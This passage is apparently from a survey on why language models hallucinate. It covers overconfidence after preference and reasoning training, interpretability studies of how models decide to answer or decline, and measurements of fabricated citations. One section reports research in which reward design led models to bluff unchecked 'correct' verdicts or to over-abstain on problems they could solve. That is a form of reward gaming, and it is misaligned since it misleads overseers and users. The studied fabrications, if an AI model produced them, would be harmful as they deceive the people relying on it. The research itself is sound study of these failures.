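| Model | Base | Tuned, with chat template | Tuned, without template |
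| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

All three tuned models still made more near-certain errors than their base models, by factors of 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) The researchers conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this for Qwen3-8B or LLaMA-3-8B. Without the template, 51% of the increase over the base model remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B.

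The test also changed more than the template. The base models' prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples, while the prompt without a template had only the question. A cleaner experiment would give both versions of a model the same text.

None of these prompts let the model decline to answer. They either told it to reply "with only the entity name" or left it to complete an answer after the question. The experiment therefore shows how a model distributes probability when it has to name something, not whether it would decline if allowed to. A separate test did permit "I do not know". That instruction removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors but only 8% of Mistral-7B's. Qwen3-8B also lost many correct answers.

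Lower accuracy explains part of the rise in ECE. If the tuned models had kept their base models' confidence and only lost accuracy, their ECE would have risen by roughly 0.08 to 0.11, between a fifth and two-fifths of the actual rise. The rest must come from higher confidence. But the accuracy figures are in doubt, because a breakdown in the paper's appendix shows the tuned models scoring higher than the base models. Mistral-7B, for example, rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA. The increase in near-certain errors also varies between tests. Qwen3-8B's rose 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in the template test.

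The direction of the effect is the same in every comparison, and it matches what OpenAI found with GPT-4. The exact multiples are much less reliable, because the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and all its models are small by current standards. The larger Qwen3 model did no better than the smaller one, but a comparison between 8 and 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about models many times that size.

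### The proposed cause

*The Alignment Paradox* puts much of the blame on preference training, and on DPO in particular. For one pair of responses, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one:

Δ = log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), which is the same as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to Δ is

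−β · e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −βσ(−βΔ)

This is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further. Suppose a pair concerns a fact that the starting model doesn't know, and both responses start with similar, very low probabilities. The researchers argue that the starting model then doesn't constrain training, and that training widens the margin by inflating the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities, until one token has nearly all the probability.

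The push never reaches zero, but it does become very small. With β = 0.1, a common setting:

| Margin Δ | Size of the push | Compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 1.3% |

The largest margins the researchers recorded in training were 36.71 on UltraFeedback and 9.03 on HH-RLHF, both preference datasets. If these are values of Δ, the push had fallen to about 0.0025 on UltraFeedback and 0.029 on HH-RLHF. Small pushes can add up over many training steps, so their size alone doesn't refute the explanation.

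The larger difficulty is that a wide margin need not produce a near-certain answer. Δ is a sum over all the tokens in two responses. If each response has 200 tokens, a margin of 10 requires an average shift of only 0.025 per token in log-probability, which need not make any single token close to certain. The margin can also grow because the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the preferred one becomes no more likely. And the theorem concerns the training pairs, while the test questions were about other things (the researchers found an overlap of one question in 22,267), so it doesn't explain why overconfidence would spread to unrelated facts.

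The pretraining loss, like the DPO loss, has a gradient that never reaches zero. It keeps raising the probability of the word that came next until that probability reaches 1. Base models stay calibrated because similar passages continue in different ways, so the updates from different continuations offset each other. Conflicting preferences would have the same effect in DPO. If 80% of raters chose one response and 20% the other, the updates would balance where σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which is at Δ = 13.9 when β = 0.1. Δ grows without limit only when the preferences all agree, as they do when a dataset has a single verdict for each pair.

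The researchers' own training runs support the theory only in part. They started from the tuned Mistral-7B, which made 1,615 near-certain errors in this test, and trained it with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass through the pairs raised the count only slightly, to 1,641. After eight passes it had reached 2,409, and accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 43.8%. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, also raised the count after a single pass, from 1,595 at β = 0.2 to 1,701 at β = 0.05. When the researchers capped the margin, eight passes no longer produced the increase. So prolonged DPO on the same pairs can make a model more overconfident, and the margin seems to be involved.

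Other results fit the theory badly. HH-RLHF produced much smaller training margins than UltraFeedback but more near-certain errors (1,718 against 1,630). Qwen3-8B showed no runaway margin under DPO, even though its released tuned version had the largest increase in the main comparison. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's high initial uncertainty, but their theorem predicts unlimited growth when uncertainty is high. The experiment therefore did not reproduce whatever made the released Qwen3-8B overconfident.

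The paper also examines where in Mistral-7B the confidence appears, by converting each layer's output into token scores and measuring the gap between the top two. In answers that ended up near-certain, the gap stayed close to zero through the first 85% of the layers and then passed 4 points, enough to make the top token about 50 times as likely as the next. The pattern was the same for right and wrong answers, and for the base model's few near-certain errors. This shows where the rise in confidence happens, but not why tuning makes it so much more common.

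### Which stage makes the difference

The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of their model after each training stage, and *The Alignment Paradox* uses these copies to track the change. The model started from the LLaMA-3.1-8B base and gave answers of about three tokens at every stage. The last column converts the entropy of the first token, the paper's measure of uncertainty, into the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

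| Stage | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | Equally likely first tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 17 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 7 |

Every stage made the model more overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number of near-certain errors before any preference training. DPO added the most, 363, and reinforcement learning added another 231, even though that stage did not reward answers to trivia questions. More than half of the increase therefore came from stages other than DPO, so DPO's loss alone cannot explain all of it.

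The researchers attribute the first jump to the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which favours putting all the probability on a single target answer. But pretraining uses the same loss, so the training examples are a more likely explanation. If nearly all of them answer the question directly, the model learns to answer directly whether or not it has the fact.

A second series, from Mistral-7B to an assistant called Zephyr, shows how much the measurement depends on answer style. Near-certain errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The count fell to 13 because of a change in style, not because the model had become more cautious. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in wording lowers the average probability of a sentence. With the threshold at 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473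 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

The researchers also note that uncertainty at the first token fell at each stage in this series too. This is good evidence for Tülu 3, because its answers contain little more than the name. Zephyr's answers ran to 30 or 40 tokens, so the first token may often have been a word like "The", and certainty about that word is not evidence of certainty about the fact.

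### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that six of these models hallucinated much more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models across three benchmarks. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning.

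Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, went through large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the other four by distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on reasoning text that R1 had generated. The benchmarks also measure different things. On HaluEval the model only has to choose the true answer from two candidates, so a high "hallucination rate" there means that it often picks the false answer, not that it invents one.

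Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, contrast this study with work by Yao and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it. Both studies found more hallucination in models that, like the four distilled models, had supervised training on reasoning without reinforcement learning. They disagree only about models like R1 and QwQ-32B, and two models are too few to settle the disagreement.

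Li and Ng also offer a theory of how a reward of 1 or 0 could increase hallucination. On a hard question, most attempts get a reward of 0, so the updates are erratic. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of an update divided by its squared average is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.01. The model also has to keep varying its answers to find the rare correct one, and many of these answers will be false. Finally, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time always gets 0, so training has no gradient to correct it.

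The missing gradient explains why a confident error can survive training, but not why training would create new ones. The claim about varied answers conflicts with measurements. Uncertainty about the first token fell during Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They argue from theory that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, blame overconfidence on rewards that depend only on the final answer, because a chain of reasoning with an unsupported step still earns full reward if the answer is correct.

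Reasoning training could thus reduce the number of false answers while making a model more confident in those that remain. The findings of Yao and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues would then both be right. Studies that report only a hallucination rate can't detect this, because the rate counts hesitant and near-certain errors alike.

### Rewards that pay for an unchecked claim

Training with verifiable rewards can also teach a model to make claims it has not checked, depending on which answers are rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a Python function is correct. A model that calls the function buggy must supply an input on which it fails, and a program can confirm this. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the training rewards that verdict without checking it.

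On a buggy function, the verdict "correct" is a bluff that always pays an amount b. An honest attempt pays r, but only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It should therefore favour honesty when p × r is greater than b, or

pr/b > 1

One of the coding models began with p = 0.735. If a valid counterexample receives a reward of 1 and an unchecked "correct" receives 0.6, the ratio is 1.23 and training should favor honesty. If the reward for "correct" rises to 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.82 and training should favor bluffing.

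Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, which covered code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as the model giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where that verdict was right. In runs just above 1, the model often bluffed more at first, because the correct functions in the training data also taught it to say "correct". Below 1, a model could avoid collapse only if its honest attempts improved quickly enough. In all four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In a control, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that improving brought no extra reward. All four of those runs collapsed.

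Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

The same rule applies to "I don't know", which a grader can reward without checking anything. In the school mathematics setting, a small Qwen model answered 70% of the problems correctly before this training. By the formula, it should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. When the reward for abstaining was too high, the model declined to answer at least 80% of the problems, including many it could have solved.

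## How a model comes to answer about a name it barely knows

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs an internal signal that separates names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google.

### Features for known and unknown names

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma complete facts about each, such as who directed a film. They classed a name as known if Gemma got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

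They then examined the numbers that the model computes internally at the last token of each name. To make sense of these numbers they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few active "features" drawn from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. For each one the researchers computed

separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

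Each feature's score was the share of unknown names it was active on minus the share of known names, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. The researchers scored each feature separately on four types of name and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it would work for songs as well as for players. It was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Reversing the subtraction gave a second feature, which was active on the real versions of these names.

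To switch a feature on, the researchers added a multiple of its direction d to the model's internal state x:

x_new = x + α · d

With the unknown-name feature turned on, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Turning on the known-name feature had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

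Both features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, yet they changed the chat model's behaviour, so fine-tuning seems to have reused a distinction learned in pretraining. The model's statements about itself were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

A weakness of these experiments is that the added vector was about twice as large as the internal state it was added to, so it may have produced effects that never occur in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result, raising abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the extreme value that steering reaches raised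 abstention by 12 points.

Che and Li also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names to matched questions about known ones. This transferred 12% of the usual difference in abstention, again within the range of chance. In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, they tested a broader direction, which was the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying the value along this direction transferred 89% of the difference in abstention. Removing the direction from the unknown names eliminated only 7%, so Llama probably has other mechanisms that make it decline. The single feature in Gemma is a good marker of unfamiliar names but probably a small part of what makes the model decline.

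A model can also register that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier reading Gemma 2 2B's internal state could separate invented names from real ones perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The direction in the internal state that separated the names was nearly at right angles to the one that produced refusals, and pushing the model along one version of the first direction made it fabricate more often. The angle alone is weak evidence, since the paper also found that it doesn't predict which behaviours researchers can steer.

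### A default towards declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, goes from recognizing a name to answering a question about it. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features raised or lowered which others. They then checked the main links by changing features in the original model.

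One of their questions asked what sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball".

The difference seems to come from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates them, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both other groups and let the model reply "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features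 in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

On this account, a model can fabricate because recognising a name is enough to suppress its default of declining to answer, even when it lacks the particular fact that a true answer needs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

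In the Karpathy question, several "known answer" features were active, more weakly than for Jordan but still enough to inhibit the "can't answer" features. Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, and it made up an answer to the Batson question when they activated the same features there. With its default refusal inhibited in the Karpathy question, the model still had to produce a title, and what it had learned about Karpathy made one about deep learning more likely.

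A model's choice of a wrong answer may depend more on associations between a person and a particular attribute, such as an institution or a field, than on the person's fame. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which proposes this explanation, tested models on questions with two candidate scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% when the correct candidate was more famous.

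Something similar could happen with the question about the Bronze Age wells. The model has no facts about the paper but many about the Bronze Age. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics suppress the default, as familiar names do. This is a conjecture, because they traced only questions about people.

The evidence for the circuit also comes from only a handful of names in one model, which is now two years old. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They too had to change features by much more than their normal range to get interesting effects, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features failed to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

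### How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

The default of declining to answer has to come from post-training, since a base model only continues the text. Two studies from 2024 suggest that post-training can also weaken it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a base model could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as they learned them, they began to get questions wrong that they could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage, and so did replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know".

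Kang and colleagues, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model says when it doesn't know a fact. Suppose ten training examples ask for the birth years of people the model knows nothing about. The questions don't help it predict the answers, so it minimises the loss by matching each year's probability to its frequency in the ten examples. If someone then asks about another unknown person, the model will pick a year from that range and state it as fact. If the trainers had answered all ten questions with "I don't know", the same process would have made "I don't know" the likely reply. In the experiments, models' answers to unfamiliar questions moved towards the responses in the unfamiliar training examples.

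This could help explain why near-certain errors quadrupled when Tülu 3's developers applied supervised fine-tuning. The people or models that write training answers draw on their own knowledge, so some of those answers will contain facts the model being trained hasn't learned.

Both studies used models that are now old, and the later work on familiarity doesn't repeat their training experiments. It does support the idea that recognising a name and declining to answer are separate. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A classifier using the internal state of even the smallest model could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

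A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered twelve models from four families. Real and invented names were distinguishable inside models from every family, but only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Pushing that model along its familiarity direction moved its refusal rate from 24% to 100% on well-known names, and from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. Training is one likely reason for the difference between families, since Google reported fine-tuning the earlier Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals. But the families differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test.

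### Whether confidence controls abstention

Whether a model declines to answer might depend on its confidence in the particular answer as well as its familiarity with the name. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the role of confidence with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

The researchers first made each model choose one of four answers and recorded the probability it gave to its choice, after rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

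GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The other three models in the main analysis, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, showed the same general pattern. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

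To test whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it, Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They averaged the model's internal states over 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without this intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push. Wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%, mostly because the model attempted more questions.

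The pushes were at most 6% of the size of the internal state, compared with about 200% in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, so they are less likely to have produced artificial effects. But the vector may partly encode the choice between answering and abstaining, as well as confidence, because the researchers defined a high-confidence answer as one where the model gave its best option a much higher probability than the option to abstain. If so, it would be unsurprising that adding the vector changed how often the model abstained.

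In a final round, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it still abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%.

These results show that a model can use something like confidence to decide whether to answer, at least when a prompt invites it to abstain. It's less clear how far they apply to invented details. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers, so the model never has to make one up, while someone who asks what a paper argues supplies none. The confidence signal also appeared only after Gemma had processed the four options, and the researchers found almost no trace of it at the end of the question itself.

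### Are half-known names riskier than unknown ones?

If recognising a name is enough to suppress the default, models should fabricate most about names they recognise but have few facts about. Kang and colleagues' account leads to the same prediction when trainers use "I don't know" only for wholly unfamiliar questions. Let a be the chance that the model answers a question, and k the chance that it has the fact when it answers. Then

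share of questions with an invented answer = a × (1 − k)

The prediction holds if a rises sooner than k as names become more familiar. These figures are made up to illustrate it:

| Name | a | k | Invented answers | Invented answers if the model never declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Half-known | 0.80 | 0.30 | 56% | 70% |
| Famous | 0.98 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |

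Fabrication peaks at names the model knows slightly only if the model usually declines questions about unknown names. A model that always answers will fabricate most about the names it knows least.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognize a name before they know facts about it. In Brzezinka's Polish models, recognition was near its ceiling at 1.5 billion parameters. But under a strict grader, the model of that size gave fully correct answers about none of 42 famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for only 19. *The Alignment Paradox* also found that wrong answers given with near certainty were most frequent for subjects with moderate numbers of Wikipedia views, although its main test didn't let the models decline to answer.

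Models can also fabricate answers about wholly unknown names, and the risk depends partly on the question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, such as which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to, and the models often made up answers. They did so more when the relation between subject and answer was close to linear, meaning that one fixed transformation roughly turns the model's representation of any subject into that of its answer. A plausible reason is that such a transformation gives some output for any name, known or not.

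*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests involving things that don't exist. On average, the models went along with non-existent packages for the JavaScript registry npm on 94% of prompts, and with non-existent Java interfaces on 33%. For misspelled names of real packages, the rate was 14%. This low rate doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction about half-known names, because a model may know the real package well and notice the misspelling.

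A model can also treat a made-up name as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave current models synthetic personal names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise between 14% and 20% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5%. Some names that researchers count as unknown may therefore override the default in the same way as Karpathy's did.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave in much the same way towards non-existent concepts as towards rare ones. This result fits the prediction least well. If half-known names were much riskier than unknown ones, models should behave differently towards the two, unless most of the rare concepts were effectively unknown to them.

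The prediction is therefore plausible for models that often decline, but its most direct support is still the contrast between Karpathy and Batson in a single model. A proper test would ask one model the same questions about names ranging from invented to famous, allow it to decline, and count the fabricated answers at each level of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues had such names in their data but discarded those in the middle of the range.

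## Invented references and invented contents of sources

Fabrications are easy to count in scientific references, because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't. But a model can also get a source wrong in ways that a title search won't reveal. The table shows four kinds of error, with the paper on Bronze Age wells as the example.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
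| Non-existent reference | The model cites a paper about the wells that nobody wrote | Search for the title |
| Real reference, wrong details | It names the real 2009 paper but adds two invented co-authors | Compare it with the catalogue record |
| Real source, invented contents | It claims that the paper counts fourteen wells, when the paper gives no number | Read the paper |
| Unread document | It summarises an attachment that never loaded | Check what text the model received |

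Most studies count non-existent references, and some also count wrong details, which can change the result a lot. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested two chatbots on neurocritical care questions. It reports that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's matched no real publication. These non-existent references made up 39% of GPT's faulty references and 68% of Grok's, so about 69% of all GPT's references and 74% of Grok's contained some error. Grok therefore looks almost twice as unreliable as GPT when only non-existent references are counted, but the two look about equally unreliable when all errors are included.

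An early test, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), checked all 636 references in 84 short literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references were entirely fabricated.

### Twenty-six models asked for a missing reference

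Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, with its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier (either a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code for a publication). The models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. They had no web search, so they had to answer from memory.

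The researchers searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each title and checked near-matches by hand. They called a reference fabricated if no index had the title, verifiable if the paper existed and an identifier led to it, and a partial match if the title was real but had no working identifier.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer. These averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable reference. Among the five models released in 2026, the fabrication rate averaged 35.3%.

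A model can have a low fabrication rate because it answers less often. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0%. At most 38% of Opus 4.8's responses named a real paper, compared with at least 77% of Sonnet 4.5's. The two models may know different papers, so this comparison doesn't show how many correct references Opus 4.8 withheld.

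Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. Every other model declined less than 3%, and most never did. So 24 of the 26 models almost always produced a reference when the request presupposed one.

Even when a model cited a real paper, it often got the authors wrong. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Usually the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. One plausible reason is that in-text citations use the first author's name, so that name appears next to the topic in training data much more often than the rest.

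| Model | Verifiable references (% of responses) | Authors correct (% of verifiable references) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4 | 21.6 |

No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses. PubMed numbers are close to arbitrary, and one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue around the heart but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

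The choice of passages may have raised the fabrication rate. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication. There may be no real paper that fits such a passage well, yet the prompt told the model that a reference was missing. The researchers adjusted for differences in which passages each model saw, but they adjusted to the same mix of 50 passages with fabricated references and 19 without, so the 55.4% figure may not apply to ordinary text. The models didn't simply repeat the published fabrications, since the titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

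### How the request changes the rate

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked the same 144 questions in five ways to test the effect of the request. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. The second version required all the references to come from a set period, typically five years, ending in 2025. The third asked for a survey of the field with eight references, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to documents from its training. The last combined all of these constraints. The table shows the percentage of references that the researchers could match to a real publication. It omits the fourth version, which had only small effects.

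| Model | Basic prompt | Range of years | Survey with eight references | All constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

When restricted to a range of years, the models still supplied about five references each time, and at most 2.6% fell outside the range. They met the conditions that only required writing a suitable date, but the researchers could not find most of the papers they named.

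A reference without a match isn't necessarily fabricated. The researchers classed 36% to 61% of references as "unresolved" because their titles partly matched a database record. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. But the share they classed as clearly fabricated also rose with the range of years, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o.

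Naser found that recency had the same effect in ten commercial models. He asked them for either the most influential papers on a topic or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten did worse on recent work, and the average hallucination rate was 74.1% for recent advances and 55.0% for influential papers. The prompts also required the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, which conflict if fewer than eight papers meet that standard.

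The direction of Naser's result is more reliable than the percentages. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database record, and 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79. An automated check of 75 references in that band found that 71 were real, so most of the "hallucinations" were probably real papers with some details wrong. The rates for individual models, which range from 11.4% to 56.8%, are even harder to interpret. They appear to include prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from, which would explain why the overall average of 42% is lower than the rate for either kind of request.

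Recent papers are also less familiar to a model, because fewer documents in its training text mention them. So these experiments don't show that a strict request makes a model invent more when the papers are equally familiar. The request may only point the model towards papers it doesn't know. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied the topic instead, having GPT-4o write literature reviews on different mental disorders. Naser reports that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

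Asking for more references has no clear effect on the share that are false. In Zhao, Tang and Qian's experiment, the survey prompt lowered that share for Claude Sonnet and raised it for Qwen, but the prompt also changed the style of the answer, not just the number of references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references and found no consistent difference in the share, although it ranged from 14% to 95% across models. But a longer list contains more fabrications even if the share stays the same. Claude Sonnet's clearly fabricated references rose from about 0.8 per answer with the basic prompt to 1.3 with the survey prompt.

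Naser also notes that ten models produced no references in 3,030 explanations of the same topics, and argues that models invent references only when someone asks for them. But the prompts included an instruction not to cite anything, so the result shows only that the models followed it. Topaz's experience suggests that models can invent references unasked. He told Lin (2026), in the Chinese interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked its references. The journal's editor then questioned one, which turned out to be a non-existent paper that the chatbot had added.

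### Links about Hungarian companies

Varga (2026), in the single-author preprint *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, looked at web links instead of papers. Varga asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o seven questions in Hungarian about each of 100 companies, half of them well known and half obscure, and demanded a link or document number every time. A program then tried to open each of the 2,062 sources in the answers.

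| | Sources that failed |
| --- | --- |
| Well-known companies | 52.7% |
| Obscure companies | 37.9% |
| Questions about regulatory proceedings and fines | 56.8% |
| Questions about company registration | 37.6% |

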